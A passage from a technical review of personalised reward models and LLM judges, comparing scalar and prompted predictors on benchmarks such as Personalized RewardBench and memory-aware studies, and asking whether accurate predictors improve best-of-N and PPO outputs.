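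Without any user information, another off-the-shelf scalar model, InternLM2 7B, scored 66% to 75%, about the same as the 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used as a judge under the same conditions. The results therefore do not show that scalar models generally fail on new platforms while LLM judges succeed. Scalar models seem to fail when they are trained on one narrow source of comparisons, and even then only sometimes.

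### Tastes that training did not cover

Suppose a reward model has learned two shared functions, one for brevity and one for explanation. Carla, a new user, mainly wants solutions that don't require installing software. If two responses are equally brief and equally well explained, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons Carla supplies, because neither function measures what she cares about. In mathematical terms, her taste lies outside the span of the functions.

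The model can also fit the wrong preference. If the solutions without an installation happened to be shorter in Carla's first five comparisons, it would raise her weight on brevity. It would then confidently predict that she prefers a short answer that begins with a download link. In principle, a judge whose prompt includes "Carla doesn't want to install anything" avoids this problem, because it doesn't need a function learned in advance for that preference.

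Adding more reward functions helps only if the training data contain disagreements to learn them from. In *One Adapts to Any*, going from one function to two improved accuracy slightly, and adding more made almost no difference. Two functions may capture most of the differences between those users, or the data may have been too sparse to reveal more.

Wang and colleagues suspect that two functions are too few for other datasets. On PersonalLLM, where each simulated user is a mixture of ten reward models, the same meta-learned method reached 57% to 58% accuracy, compared with 61% to 63% for their own method, which adjusts many more weights. The pooled model scored about 50%, so two functions still achieved much of the improvement. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of functions caused the remaining gap.

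### Using response times to adapt to new tastes

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* addresses an easier case of new preferences, in which the features that matter are known but new users weigh them in ways the training users did not. To handle this, the paper gives the transformer each past choice and the time it took.

The argument uses a standard model of decision-making from psychology, in which evidence for A or B builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. A large difference in reward Δ makes the evidence build up faster. If z is +1 for one choice and −1 for the other, and t is the response time in the model's units, then

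$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

For Δ = 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23. For Δ = 3, they are 0.91 and 0.15. The preference is three times as strong, but the average choice only doubles. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2 and 6, which restores the correct ratio of one to three.

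The one-layer transformer in the paper's proofs can then multiply z/t by the difference in features and average the results. With enough data, this average becomes proportional to the user's true weights multiplied by a fixed matrix, which the network can learn once and use for everyone. The proof covers users whose weights never occurred in training.

The method also needs several people with the same taste to answer each question, because it averages their choices and times before dividing. The error shrinks as more of these people answer. The theory is therefore about adapting to a new group with a shared taste. To use it for a single user, that user would have to answer the same question repeatedly without simply remembering the previous answer.

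The paper tested the idea on simulated choices and on an earlier experiment about food. In the simulation, the new users' weights came from a different distribution from those in training. In the food experiment, the researchers held out a small group of the 42 participants and gave the model 16 choices as examples:

| Test and model | Information | Accuracy, known population | Accuracy, new population |
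|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one-layer transformer | Choices | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, one-layer transformer | Choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulation, GPT-2 | Choices | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulation, GPT-2 | Choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | Choices | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | Choices and times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The simulation is the clearest evidence here that a model can fail on tastes outside its training range. GPT-2 lost 23 points with choices alone, though it stayed well above chance, and only 3 points when response times were added. But the simulated people followed exactly the decision model that the formula comes from, so the test strongly favoured the method.

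The food results are more modest. Adding response times raised accuracy for the held-out people by 7 points with 16 examples and by 2 points with four. These people were from the same experiment as everyone else, and nothing shows that their tastes were unusual. Participants chose between two gambles, each with an equal chance of giving them either of two foods. They had already rated every food, and the model received those ratings as its features, so it had to learn only how each person chose between gambles. A chat assistant would first have to work out which features of an answer matter to the user.

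## Whether judges use what they are told about the user

A good accuracy score doesn't prove that an LLM judge uses information about a user to predict that user's choices, though supporters of context-augmented judges assume it does. A judge that ignores the user and picks the response most people would like can still score well, as GPT-4 did on PRISM when its prompt contained almost nothing about the participants. Better evidence comes from changing the user context while keeping the two responses the same, or from comparing the judge's choices with those of the people the context describes.

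### From a raw profile to the true rubric

*Personalized RewardBench*, Ma and colleagues' benchmark of Stack Exchange questions, tests judges and reward models with no user information, a profile of ten earlier posts, a rubric that another model infers from the profile, or the asker's true rubric.

Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025) was the most accurate judge when given no user information, reaching 72% to 76% depending on the subject. GPT-5.1 (late 2025) reached 65% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) fell between the two on average.

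Adding the raw profile to the prompt lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues explain that reward models learn from requests and responses, not from old forum posts, so the profile is unfamiliar input. This is plausible for the trained reward models that made up most of the test, but less so for general LLMs, which often process long prompts with mixed contents. The published results are averages over each series of models, so the loss for any single judge is unknown. Profiles did raise most scores of the larger models that the team had trained on Chatbot Arena.

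The team then trained a language model, called the planner, to write a rubric from the question and the profile. They used the LaMP-QA training set, which has about 24,000 other questions with their profiles and true rubrics. Giving the reward models this inferred rubric instead of the profile recovered the lost accuracy and often made them more accurate than they were without any user information.

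This suggests that the profiles contained useful information that the reward models could not extract on their own. But the planner may also have learned what people in general want in an answer to a given kind of question. Ma and colleagues did not test a planner that received only the question, so it is unclear how much the profiles contributed.

With the true rubric in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response in 97.8% of arts questions, 99.1% of lifestyle questions and 98.6% of society questions. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that it is hard to work out what the user wants but easy to check the responses against a known list.

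However, the test makes the checking unusually easy, because Gemini 3 Flash had itself written one response to follow the rubric and the other to avoid it. The chosen responses also shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much of their wording with the rubric as the rejected ones. Two ordinary responses might each cover three of the five points, and the judge would have to decide which points mattered more.

Other judges also did well when told what the user wanted, so the result doesn't depend only on Gemini recognising its own work. Qwen2.5-32B (2024) almost always agreed with human raters about which response fitted the rubric better. It was more lenient, though, giving the rejected responses an average of 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.12 from the humans. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gave a GPT-4.1 judge (2025) the user's true intent and had it rate how badly responses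 had misused stored preferences. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, found a similar bottleneck in systems that write personalised responses. Their simulated users have a preferred style but never state it. The best standard system, which inferred the style from two earlier messages, won 1.79 comparisons with an unpersonalised response for every one it lost. With four messages it won 2.21, and a version given the true preference won 2.88. The benchmark links users' writing to their tastes at random, so an LLM can't use its general knowledge of people to infer the style. Inference may be easier with real users.

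### Reversing a user's past choices

A model that infers a user's tastes from past choices should change its predictions when someone swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices. The small reward models that Wang and colleagues trained to use past comparisons mostly failed this test, keeping 86% of their correct predictions. A model that used the history perfectly would have changed all of them, because the test included only swaps that reversed the right answer. To ensure this, the researchers found all the simulated users who could have made the choices in each altered history, and kept the history only if every one of these users would pick the other response in the new pair.

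On the helpfulness-or-honesty data, these models had memorised their training pairs and did little better than chance on new requests. Most of their correct predictions on those requests were probably lucky, so there was little reason to expect a swap to change them. The test is more useful for explaining why these models failed than for finding hidden faults in accurate ones.

Wang and colleagues told the small Qwen model to pay attention to the labels during both training and testing, but this did not solve the problem. On the data with two kinds of user, the share of correct predictions that changed after a swap rose from 6.8% to 9.0%, and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0%. With four kinds of user, that share fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.8%.

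These results are weak evidence about the best prompted judges. They come from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small 2024 models trained on simulated users to output scores. A large general LLM is much better at following an instruction about labels, but Wang and colleagues did not test the swap on one. The nearest evidence is from He and colleagues, whose prompted judges lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy when the examples came from the wrong annotator. This suggests that those LLMs, from 2024 and early 2025, used some information about the individual, but not much. Training may also work better with larger models or different data, as it did in the 2025 workshop paper on feedback histories and for P-GenRM.

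### Storing the choices in the model's weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, storing the user's past choices in the reward model's own weights, is a form of test-time training, which means changing some of a model's weights while it is in use. It proceeds as follows:

1. **Read each past pair.** The model processes the chosen and the rejected response separately, each with its request. At the last token of each response, it takes the internal activations k⁺ and k⁻, two lists of numbers that summarise what it has read.
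2. **Find the direction of reward.** The weights of the final layer determine which internal changes raise the score. A learned matrix converts them into a direction v.
3. **Update the weights.** In every sixth layer, the model adds η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to one weight matrix for each past pair, where η is the step size.

4. **Score new responses.** The model uses the updated matrix only at the last token of a new response.

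In a simplified network with one such layer, where v equals the final layer's weights, the reward of a new response with activation k changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,\lVert v\rVert^2 \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$$

Suppose the activation has two numbers, the first for brevity and the second for explanation. Ana picked a short response with activation (1, 0) over a long one with (0, 1). Let η be 0.5 and the squared length of v be 1. The score of a new short response with activation (0.9, 0.2) rises by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.35. The score of a new long response with activation (0.1, 0.8) falls by 0.35. If the shared model scored the new long response 0.4 higher than the new short one, the updated model scores the short one 0.3 higher.

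Swapping the labels in Ana's history reverses the change, so the model would favour the long response by 1.1. But a swap doesn't always reverse the prediction. If the shared model had favoured the short response by 1, the model would still favour that response by 0.3 after learning from the swapped choice. This may be why swaps changed only 78% of the full model's correct predictions.

The gain depends on the details of the update, as Wang and colleagues showed by changing one part at a time:

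| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Updates at every token | 59.5% | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Updates that help predict text, not preferences | 50.1% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Full method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Storing the history in the weights is therefore not enough. The update also has to push the chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions and treat each response as a whole. Putting the past comparisons back into the prompt changed the full method's accuracy by less than half a point, so the weights seem to hold most of what the model could use.

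The method is 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the model separately for each prediction. But it needs access to the model's weights, so it can't repair a judge that a developer uses through a provider's API.

### What people think of answers based on their memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people judged whether answers made good use of what an assistant knew about them. The participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of their recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine of the person's memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two answers, one with the memories and one without.

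An LLM screened the pairs and kept 15 per person in which the memories made the largest difference. Participants compared the two answers without being told which was which, and could call one "slightly better" or "much better" or say that they were about the same. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had 821 judgments. The results depended on how strongly the prompt encouraged the use of memories:

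| Instruction about memories | Preferred with memories | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Memories did not help much even under the most careful instruction. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memories suggested starting at noon, because the person is usually most productive then. The participant found the answer without memories much better but gave no reason. The memory was clearly relevant, so a judge would have had good grounds to predict that the participant would prefer the answer that used it.

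People's preference for answers written with memories also depended on which LLM wrote them. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers written with memories 48% of the time and those written without them 37% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 31% and 60%. These percentages apply to pairs in which memories changed the answer a lot, so they don't show how often people would prefer answers written with memories in ordinary use.

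### How often people repeat their choices

Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This is rare evidence of how consistently people choose. The margin of error on the 68.0% is about 11 points with 75 comparisons, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part.

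The agreement rate is not the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time. Two independent choices then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If people instead have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is 68%. The limit for real people probably lies between these two. For strong preferences, the same calculation gives a range of 74% to 85%.

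### How the judge compared with the users

The researchers tested automatic evaluators on 291 pairs of answers in which the participant had called one much better. The LLM judge, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) at a low reasoning setting, received the request, the nine memories and both answers, and had to predict the participant's choice. They also tested Skywork V2 (2025), a scalar reward model.

| Predictor | Picked the answer with memories | Accuracy |
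|---|---|---|
| Rule that always picks the answer without memories | 0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork V2, with memories in its input | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Skywork V2, without memories in its input | 19.6% | 58.8% |

Users picked the answer with memories in 45.0% of these pairs. Together, these rates imply that the judge was right about 78% of the time when the user preferred the answer with memories, but only about 42% of the time when the user preferred the other one. The judge used the information in its prompt but seems to have overestimated how much people want to see it in an answer.

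The scalar reward model had the same problem, but more severely. Adding the memories to its input raised its rate of picking the answer with memories from 20% to 81%, while its accuracy fell. This shows that user context can strongly change a model's predictions without making them more accurate. The model wasn't trained on memories, so the result isn't evidence that scalar models are generally worse at this task.

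The order of the answers explains little of the judge's error. GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict in both orders on 77.7% of pairs, but was right on only 60.2% of those. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, averaging 76.6 out of 100 when it was right and 73.8 when it was wrong. Dong, Hu and Collier found high certainty more informative with GPT-4, but this was probably because one response in those pairs was obviously better.

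### A model with twelve features

The same researchers trained a small model on the users' choices. An LLM read ten training examples at a time, each with the user's choice, and proposed criteria that might explain the choices. After five rounds, it merged about 50 proposals into a shorter list, which in one run had 12 features, three about the use of memories and nine about the answers in general. A program can compute some features, such as the number of headings, and an LLM scores others, such as whether an answer makes unjustified assumptions about the user.

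The model then combines the features by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{user prefers the answer with memories}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j x_j\Big)$$

Here x_j is the value of feature j, usually a comparison of the two answers, measured in standard deviations from its average. The constant b and the weights w are the only parameters that training changes. The five largest weights were:

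| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| More headings in the answer with memories | +0.646 |
| Greater length of the answer with memories | +0.571 |
| Relevance of the memories to the request | +0.386 |
| Personal assumptions that the memories justify | +0.323 |
| Unwarranted personal assumptions | −0.201 |

Headings and length have nothing to do with the individual user. If the two answers are otherwise equally likely to win and the answer with memories is one standard deviation above average in both headings and length, the model predicts a 77% chance that it wins. A one-standard-deviation increase in unwarranted assumptions alone lowers its chance from 50% to 45%.

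The model was right on 72.8% of pairs from people outside its training data, almost 15 points more than the GPT-5.2 judge. It reached 67.0% with only the nine general features and 62.5% with only the three memory features. Adding the memory features therefore improved the prediction, but the general features of the answers were more useful. The researchers describe 72.8% as close to the 73.9% repeat agreement for strong preferences. There may be more room for improvement than this comparison suggests, because the best possible accuracy could be as high as 85%.

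GPT-5.2 did only slightly better when its prompt described the criteria, scoring 59.6%. That prompt also warned against favouring an answer merely because it was longer or mentioned more personal details. The trained model's advantage came largely from learning how much weight people give to each criterion, rather than from knowing which criteria might matter.

Its weights are the same for everyone, so it learns when people in general like an answer that draws on their memories, rather than each person's taste. It can't represent that Ana enjoys personal references while Ben finds them intrusive. In this respect it resembles a pooled reward model with user context in its input.

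Some of the trained model's success may also come from differences between the LLMs that wrote the answers. In the 291 pairs, people mostly preferred Gemini's answers without memories and Claude's with them. A rule that always picked the more popular version for each LLM would have been right on about 64% of these pairs, more than the judge got right. On the 110 pairs by GPT-5.2, people were almost evenly split between the two versions, so such a rule would help little. The trained model still did better than the judge on those pairs, at 66.0% to 55.5%, though the sample is small.

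The small model's confidence was more useful than the judge's. The small model was right on 83.7% of the half of pairs where it was most confident, and on 88.8% of the top quarter. A developer could use it only when it is confident and use a general reward model for the rest.

### Rewarding the appearance of personalisation

A judge may favour a response because it sounds personal, even if it was written without any information about the user. Spohn and colleagues tested this on 100 requests by prompting Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but giving it no user information. The judge, gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, then rated these responses and ordinary ones.

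| What the judge rated | Ordinary response | Fake personal response |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |
| Personalisation, with no information about the user | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalisation, with a list of user traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalisation, with a detailed persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

Without information about the user, the judge gave the fake responses very high ratings for personalisation. User context reduced this effect but did not remove it. The ratings with a persona are hard to interpret because two averages are below 2, and one of those is below the stated minimum of 1. Even so, the effect has the same direction in all three tests, although the judge considered the fake responses worse overall.

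Spohn and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the judge narrower questions, such as how persuasive or casual a response is. They then reverse the scale for a random half of the judgments, replacing a score s with 11 − s. If the judge gives everyone's responses an 8 for persuasiveness, half of those scores become 3, and the average is 5.5. A response that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of 5.5, whatever the judge's biases. The four sets of responses, including the fake personal ones, averaged between 5.40 and 5.52.

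In the full benchmark, the reversals correspond to simulated users who want opposite styles, so a system can score above the midpoint only by matching the style to the user. The method is therefore good for comparing systems in a laboratory, but it can't correct a judge's prediction for a real user, because nobody knows which scales to reverse for them.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* contains another sign that judges favour personalisation. The paper's research assistant suggested ways to tailor a literature report. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), judging for synthetic users, preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a small study, five computer science researchers and students liked about 60% of each kind. The two tests used different requests and users, so they aren't directly comparable, but the people didn't show the judge's strong preference.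 The personalised suggestions also contradicted the original request more often than the generic ones did.

### Which facts about a user matter

Judges may overvalue personal touches partly because they treat too many facts about the user as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had three annotators and five LLMs decide whether facts about real users should affect the answers to new requests. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40% to 60%. For example, an untrained Qwen model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales.

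The LLMs agreed with each other more than with the human annotators. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, average agreement was 0.60 among the LLMs, 0.43 among the annotators, and 0.30 between LLMs and annotators. A majority vote of several LLM judges is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Training on human decisions helped a small model, Qwen3-4B, select relevant facts. Before training, 27% of the facts it selected were relevant according to the majority of annotators, and reinforcement learning raised this to 61%. The best untrained LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 37%. Because the training used the majority's decisions, it taught the model what people in general consider relevant, not what each individual user considers relevant.

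The same annotators then compared personalised answers with generic ones, using only facts that the majority had called relevant. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference and 5 strongly favours the personalised answer, their average was 3.18. In 54.6% of ratings, the personalised answer was no better than the generic one. The five LLMs were all more favourable:

| Judge | Released | Average rating | Correlation with human average |
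|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 3.41 | 0.11 |

The correlations are weak, but the annotators' ratings also correlated weakly with each other, at 0.33. The ratings of a fourth person who agreed with them to the same extent would correlate at roughly 0.44 with the average of the three. The best judges come fairly close to this, so much of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste. Llama's high average is a separate problem because it would make personalisation look much more successful than it was, though its ratings might still help rank several personalised answers.

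Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned facts about the user, with phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning". The newer commercial judges gave such answers lower ratings, by 0.07 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.39 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. People's ratings differed by only 0.03 points between answers with and without such phrases. Claude also rarely wrote them itself. Across the five LLMs, those that mentioned personal facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90. A developer who uses the same LLM to write and judge answers could therefore reinforce that LLM's habits.

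Small reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3, similar to the stronger LLMs. They had little training data, since the study collected only 1,101 ratings. The annotators were rating answers on behalf of other people, so even a judge that matched them perfectly might fail to predict what the actual users would choose.

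## Whether better prediction gives better responses

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a predictor ranks responses that already exist, but a developer also wants to produce responses that the user will like better. An algorithm can generate or adjust responses and keep the ones with high predicted rewards. This search favours both good responses and responses that the predictor overrates.

Suppose an LLM writes 16 candidate answers for Ana. Her true rewards for them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds independent errors of the same size. The predictor would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The predicted rewards have a standard deviation of √2, so the top-scoring answer has a predicted reward about 2.5 above average. On average, half of that comes from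 Ana's true reward and half from prediction error. She therefore gets an answer that is on average 1.25 better than the mean, while the best of the 16 is on average 1.77 better.

Independent errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a predictor gives too much credit for headings, reinforcement learning can teach the LLM to put headings everywhere, and the resulting responses may be unlike any in the test pairs. Test pairs can also be easier to rank than best-of-N candidates, because the responses in a pair often come from different LLMs, while the candidates all come from one and usually differ less.

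### Three ways to use a personal reward

For best-of-N sampling, either family of predictor can rank the candidates, although a pairwise judge needs a tournament to do it.

Reward-guided decoding steers the LLM while it writes. At each step, the program takes the most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

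where π is the LLM's probability for the token, y_{<t} is the text so far, and λ sets the strength of the personal reward. With ten candidate tokens per step, a 200-token answer requires 2,000 rewards. That suits a fast scalar model and practically rules out a judge that writes an explanation each time. But most scalar models learned from complete responses, so their scores for half a sentence may mean little.

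In reinforcement learning, the judge scores responses before the user asks anything, so its slowness is less of a problem. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM this way. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider a separate training run for each user infeasible at scale. A developer would more likely train one LLM to adapt its responses to user context. A single reward for a whole response also gives the LLM little guidance about which parts to change. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) addresses this by giving one copy of the LLM the user's rubric and using it to train a copy without the rubric, token by token.

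### Accuracy before and after steering

Rezk and colleagues tested whether accurate reward models are also good at steering. They introduced a measure called policy accuracy, which uses the same held-out pairs as ordinary accuracy but ranks them by the full decoding score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, y_t)\big]$$

Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the user's chosen response has the higher s. If the weighted rewards are higher by 2 for the chosen response but the LLM's log-probabilities are lower by 3, the pair counts as an error even though the reward model ranked the two responses correctly.

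On Reddit summaries, with an LLM of 1.7 billion parameters, the two measures often disagreed:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small separate network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| Reward factorization, adapted for steering | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| LLM without any reward | – | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. The other methods in the table made the LLM worse at ranking the pairs than it was without a reward. Across the three sizes of LLM tested on these summaries, Kendall's τ between a reward model's accuracy and how well it steered the LLM was 0.08 to 0.31. A developer who picked the more accurate of two reward models would have picked the better one for steering only 54% to 65% of the time. The exact size of these correlations is very uncertain, because they come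 from about eight methods and from LLMs that are tiny by current standards.

On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29, but the test was small, using one comparison from each of 139 users to save computation. The sample also seems to have been unrepresentative, since the pooled model scored 77.9% on it and only 64.5% on the full test set. No personalised method clearly beat the pooled model at steering.

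### Comparing responses with users' own texts

Even policy accuracy only ranks existing texts. To test generated ones, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they had written for them. An LLM writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the researcher's own title. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

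| Method | Reward model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Reward factorization, adapted | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A pooled model with 85% accuracy and a factorized model with near-chance accuracy led to almost the same overlap. Much of the small improvement over the plain LLM may therefore come from the decoding procedure rather than the rewards. VPL's average is low partly because its results varied greatly between training runs.

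The pooled model rated the titles it had steered above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although steering had raised overlap with the researchers' titles by only half a point. We would expect this if steering finds titles that the reward model overrates, so a reward model shouldn't grade responses that it helped produce.

The best method put past examples in the prompt of the LLM that wrote the title, and used no reward. It scored higher than the reward-guided methods with LLMs of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the better reward-guided methods scored about 1.5 points higher than it did with LLMs of 0.5 and 1.5 billion. If the LLM that writes the response is capable, it may be better to give the user's history to that LLM than to a predictor.

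A model can often choose the right title in this test by checking which one fits the abstract, because each rejected title belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract. This would explain why the pooled model does so well without knowing anything about the researcher. The 85% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts personal taste, and a gap between that accuracy and the quality of personalised titles is less surprising. Overlap with the researcher's own title is also an imperfect target, because the researcher might prefer a generated one.

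### Six reward models used for best-of-16 and PPO

*Personalized RewardBench* includes a similar check on its own accuracy scores. Ma and colleagues took six off-the-shelf scalar models and used each to improve a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. In the other, it supplied the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A 32-billion-parameter judge with the asker's true rubric then scored the responses from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three subjects, the results were:

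| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model gave the best responses, but the least accurate, InternLM2 1.8B, came second in both tests. Spearman's correlation between accuracy and the final score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The paper presents this as strong evidence that its benchmark predicts the quality of responses. But with six models, both correlations are far below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance. Leaving out InternLM2 1.8B would raise them to 0.70 and 0.90, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on one model.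 The paper points out that it measured each model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject, but measuring accuracy precisely doesn't make up for having only six models to rank.

Rankings from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench correlated even more weakly with the results (0.03 to 0.14). That comparison favours the newer benchmark because it uses the same kind of rubrics to define the right answer and to score the final responses. The reward models also had no information about the users, so the experiment can't show whether a better personal predictor gives better personal responses.

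PPO produced both the best and the worst results. Best-of-16 improved on the original LLM with every reward model, but PPO made the LLM worse with two of them. With InternLM2 20B, PPO's score fell below 0.01 in two of the three subjects. A likely reason is that Ma and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so the LLM could learn to exploit errors in the reward. Best-of-N is less prone to this because it can only choose among responses that the original LLM generates.

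### When more candidates stop helping

*Test-Time Personalization* gives a formula for how much best-of-N can gain. If a reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true rewards, the average true reward of the selected response is roughly

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma c \sqrt{\ln N}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the true rewards and c is a constant. The gain grows slowly even for a perfect selector. Going from five candidates to 30 increases it by only 45%. If ρ is zero, extra candidates add nothing, and if it is negative, they make the result worse.

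A respectable average correlation can hide two problems. For some users, the model gives nearly every response the same score, which the paper calls collapse. For some requests, it ranks the candidates backwards. If α is the share of users with collapsed scores and β the share of requests ranked backwards among the rest, the correlation that matters for best-of-N is

$$\rho_{\text{eff}} = (1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_+ - \beta\,|\bar\rho_-|\big]$$

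where the two averages cover the requests with positive and negative correlations. On LaMP-4, a task of writing news headlines in a journalist's style, the paper measured:

| Reward model | Users with collapsed scores | Requests ranked backwards | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 33% | 45% | 0.02 |
| One per user | 20% | 33% | 0.09 |
| One per user, with predicted uncertainty | 0% | 8% | 0.47 |

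The last model predicts both a score m and a variance v for each text, and it trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}$$

where y is the text's actual overlap with the user's own writing. When the model can't predict an example well, it can raise v, which reduces the example's influence on m. A further training term helps it to rank the best candidates. Across five writing tasks, with 30 candidates, this model achieved 51% to 84% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have. It had favourable conditions, since the tests used only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories.

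With less training data, adding candidates eventually reduced overlap. When the model trained on a tenth of each user's history, overlap peaked at 0.134 with five candidates and fell to 0.130 with 30. With half the history, it peaked at 0.145 with 15 candidates and fell to 0.141 with 30. The formula can't produce such a peak because it assumes that the model is equally reliable for average and excellent responses. The paper acknowledges that reliability is usually lower among the best candidates, which best-of-N has to tell apart.

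Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found a similar limit for general reward models. They generated 64 responses per request on nine datasets and gave four off-the-shelf scalar models the user's profile and each response. The best of the four achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement in overlap with the user's text on any dataset, and less than 12% on eight of them. A network of about 3 million parameters, trained on candidates labelled by their overlap, did better on every dataset and kept improving as the number of candidates grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same labels did better still. Scalar models can therefore make good use of many candidates, but it seems very important to train them on the kind of candidates and the target they will be used with.

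The small network can also steer the LLM at tokens where the LLM is uncertain. On two of three types of task, this worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four complete responses, and it used only the compute needed to write one. On news headlines, steering was worse than no selection.

### A prompted judge against a trained user model

*Test-Time Personalization* also compared its trained model with LLM judges on LaMP-4. One judge was Qwen3-4B with a persona of the user in its prompt. It picked a headline from 30 candidates by a knockout tournament of 29 comparisons:

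| Selector | Overlap with the user's headline | Change from random choice | Scoring time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.155 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B tournament | 0.157 | +1.3% | 1.63 seconds |
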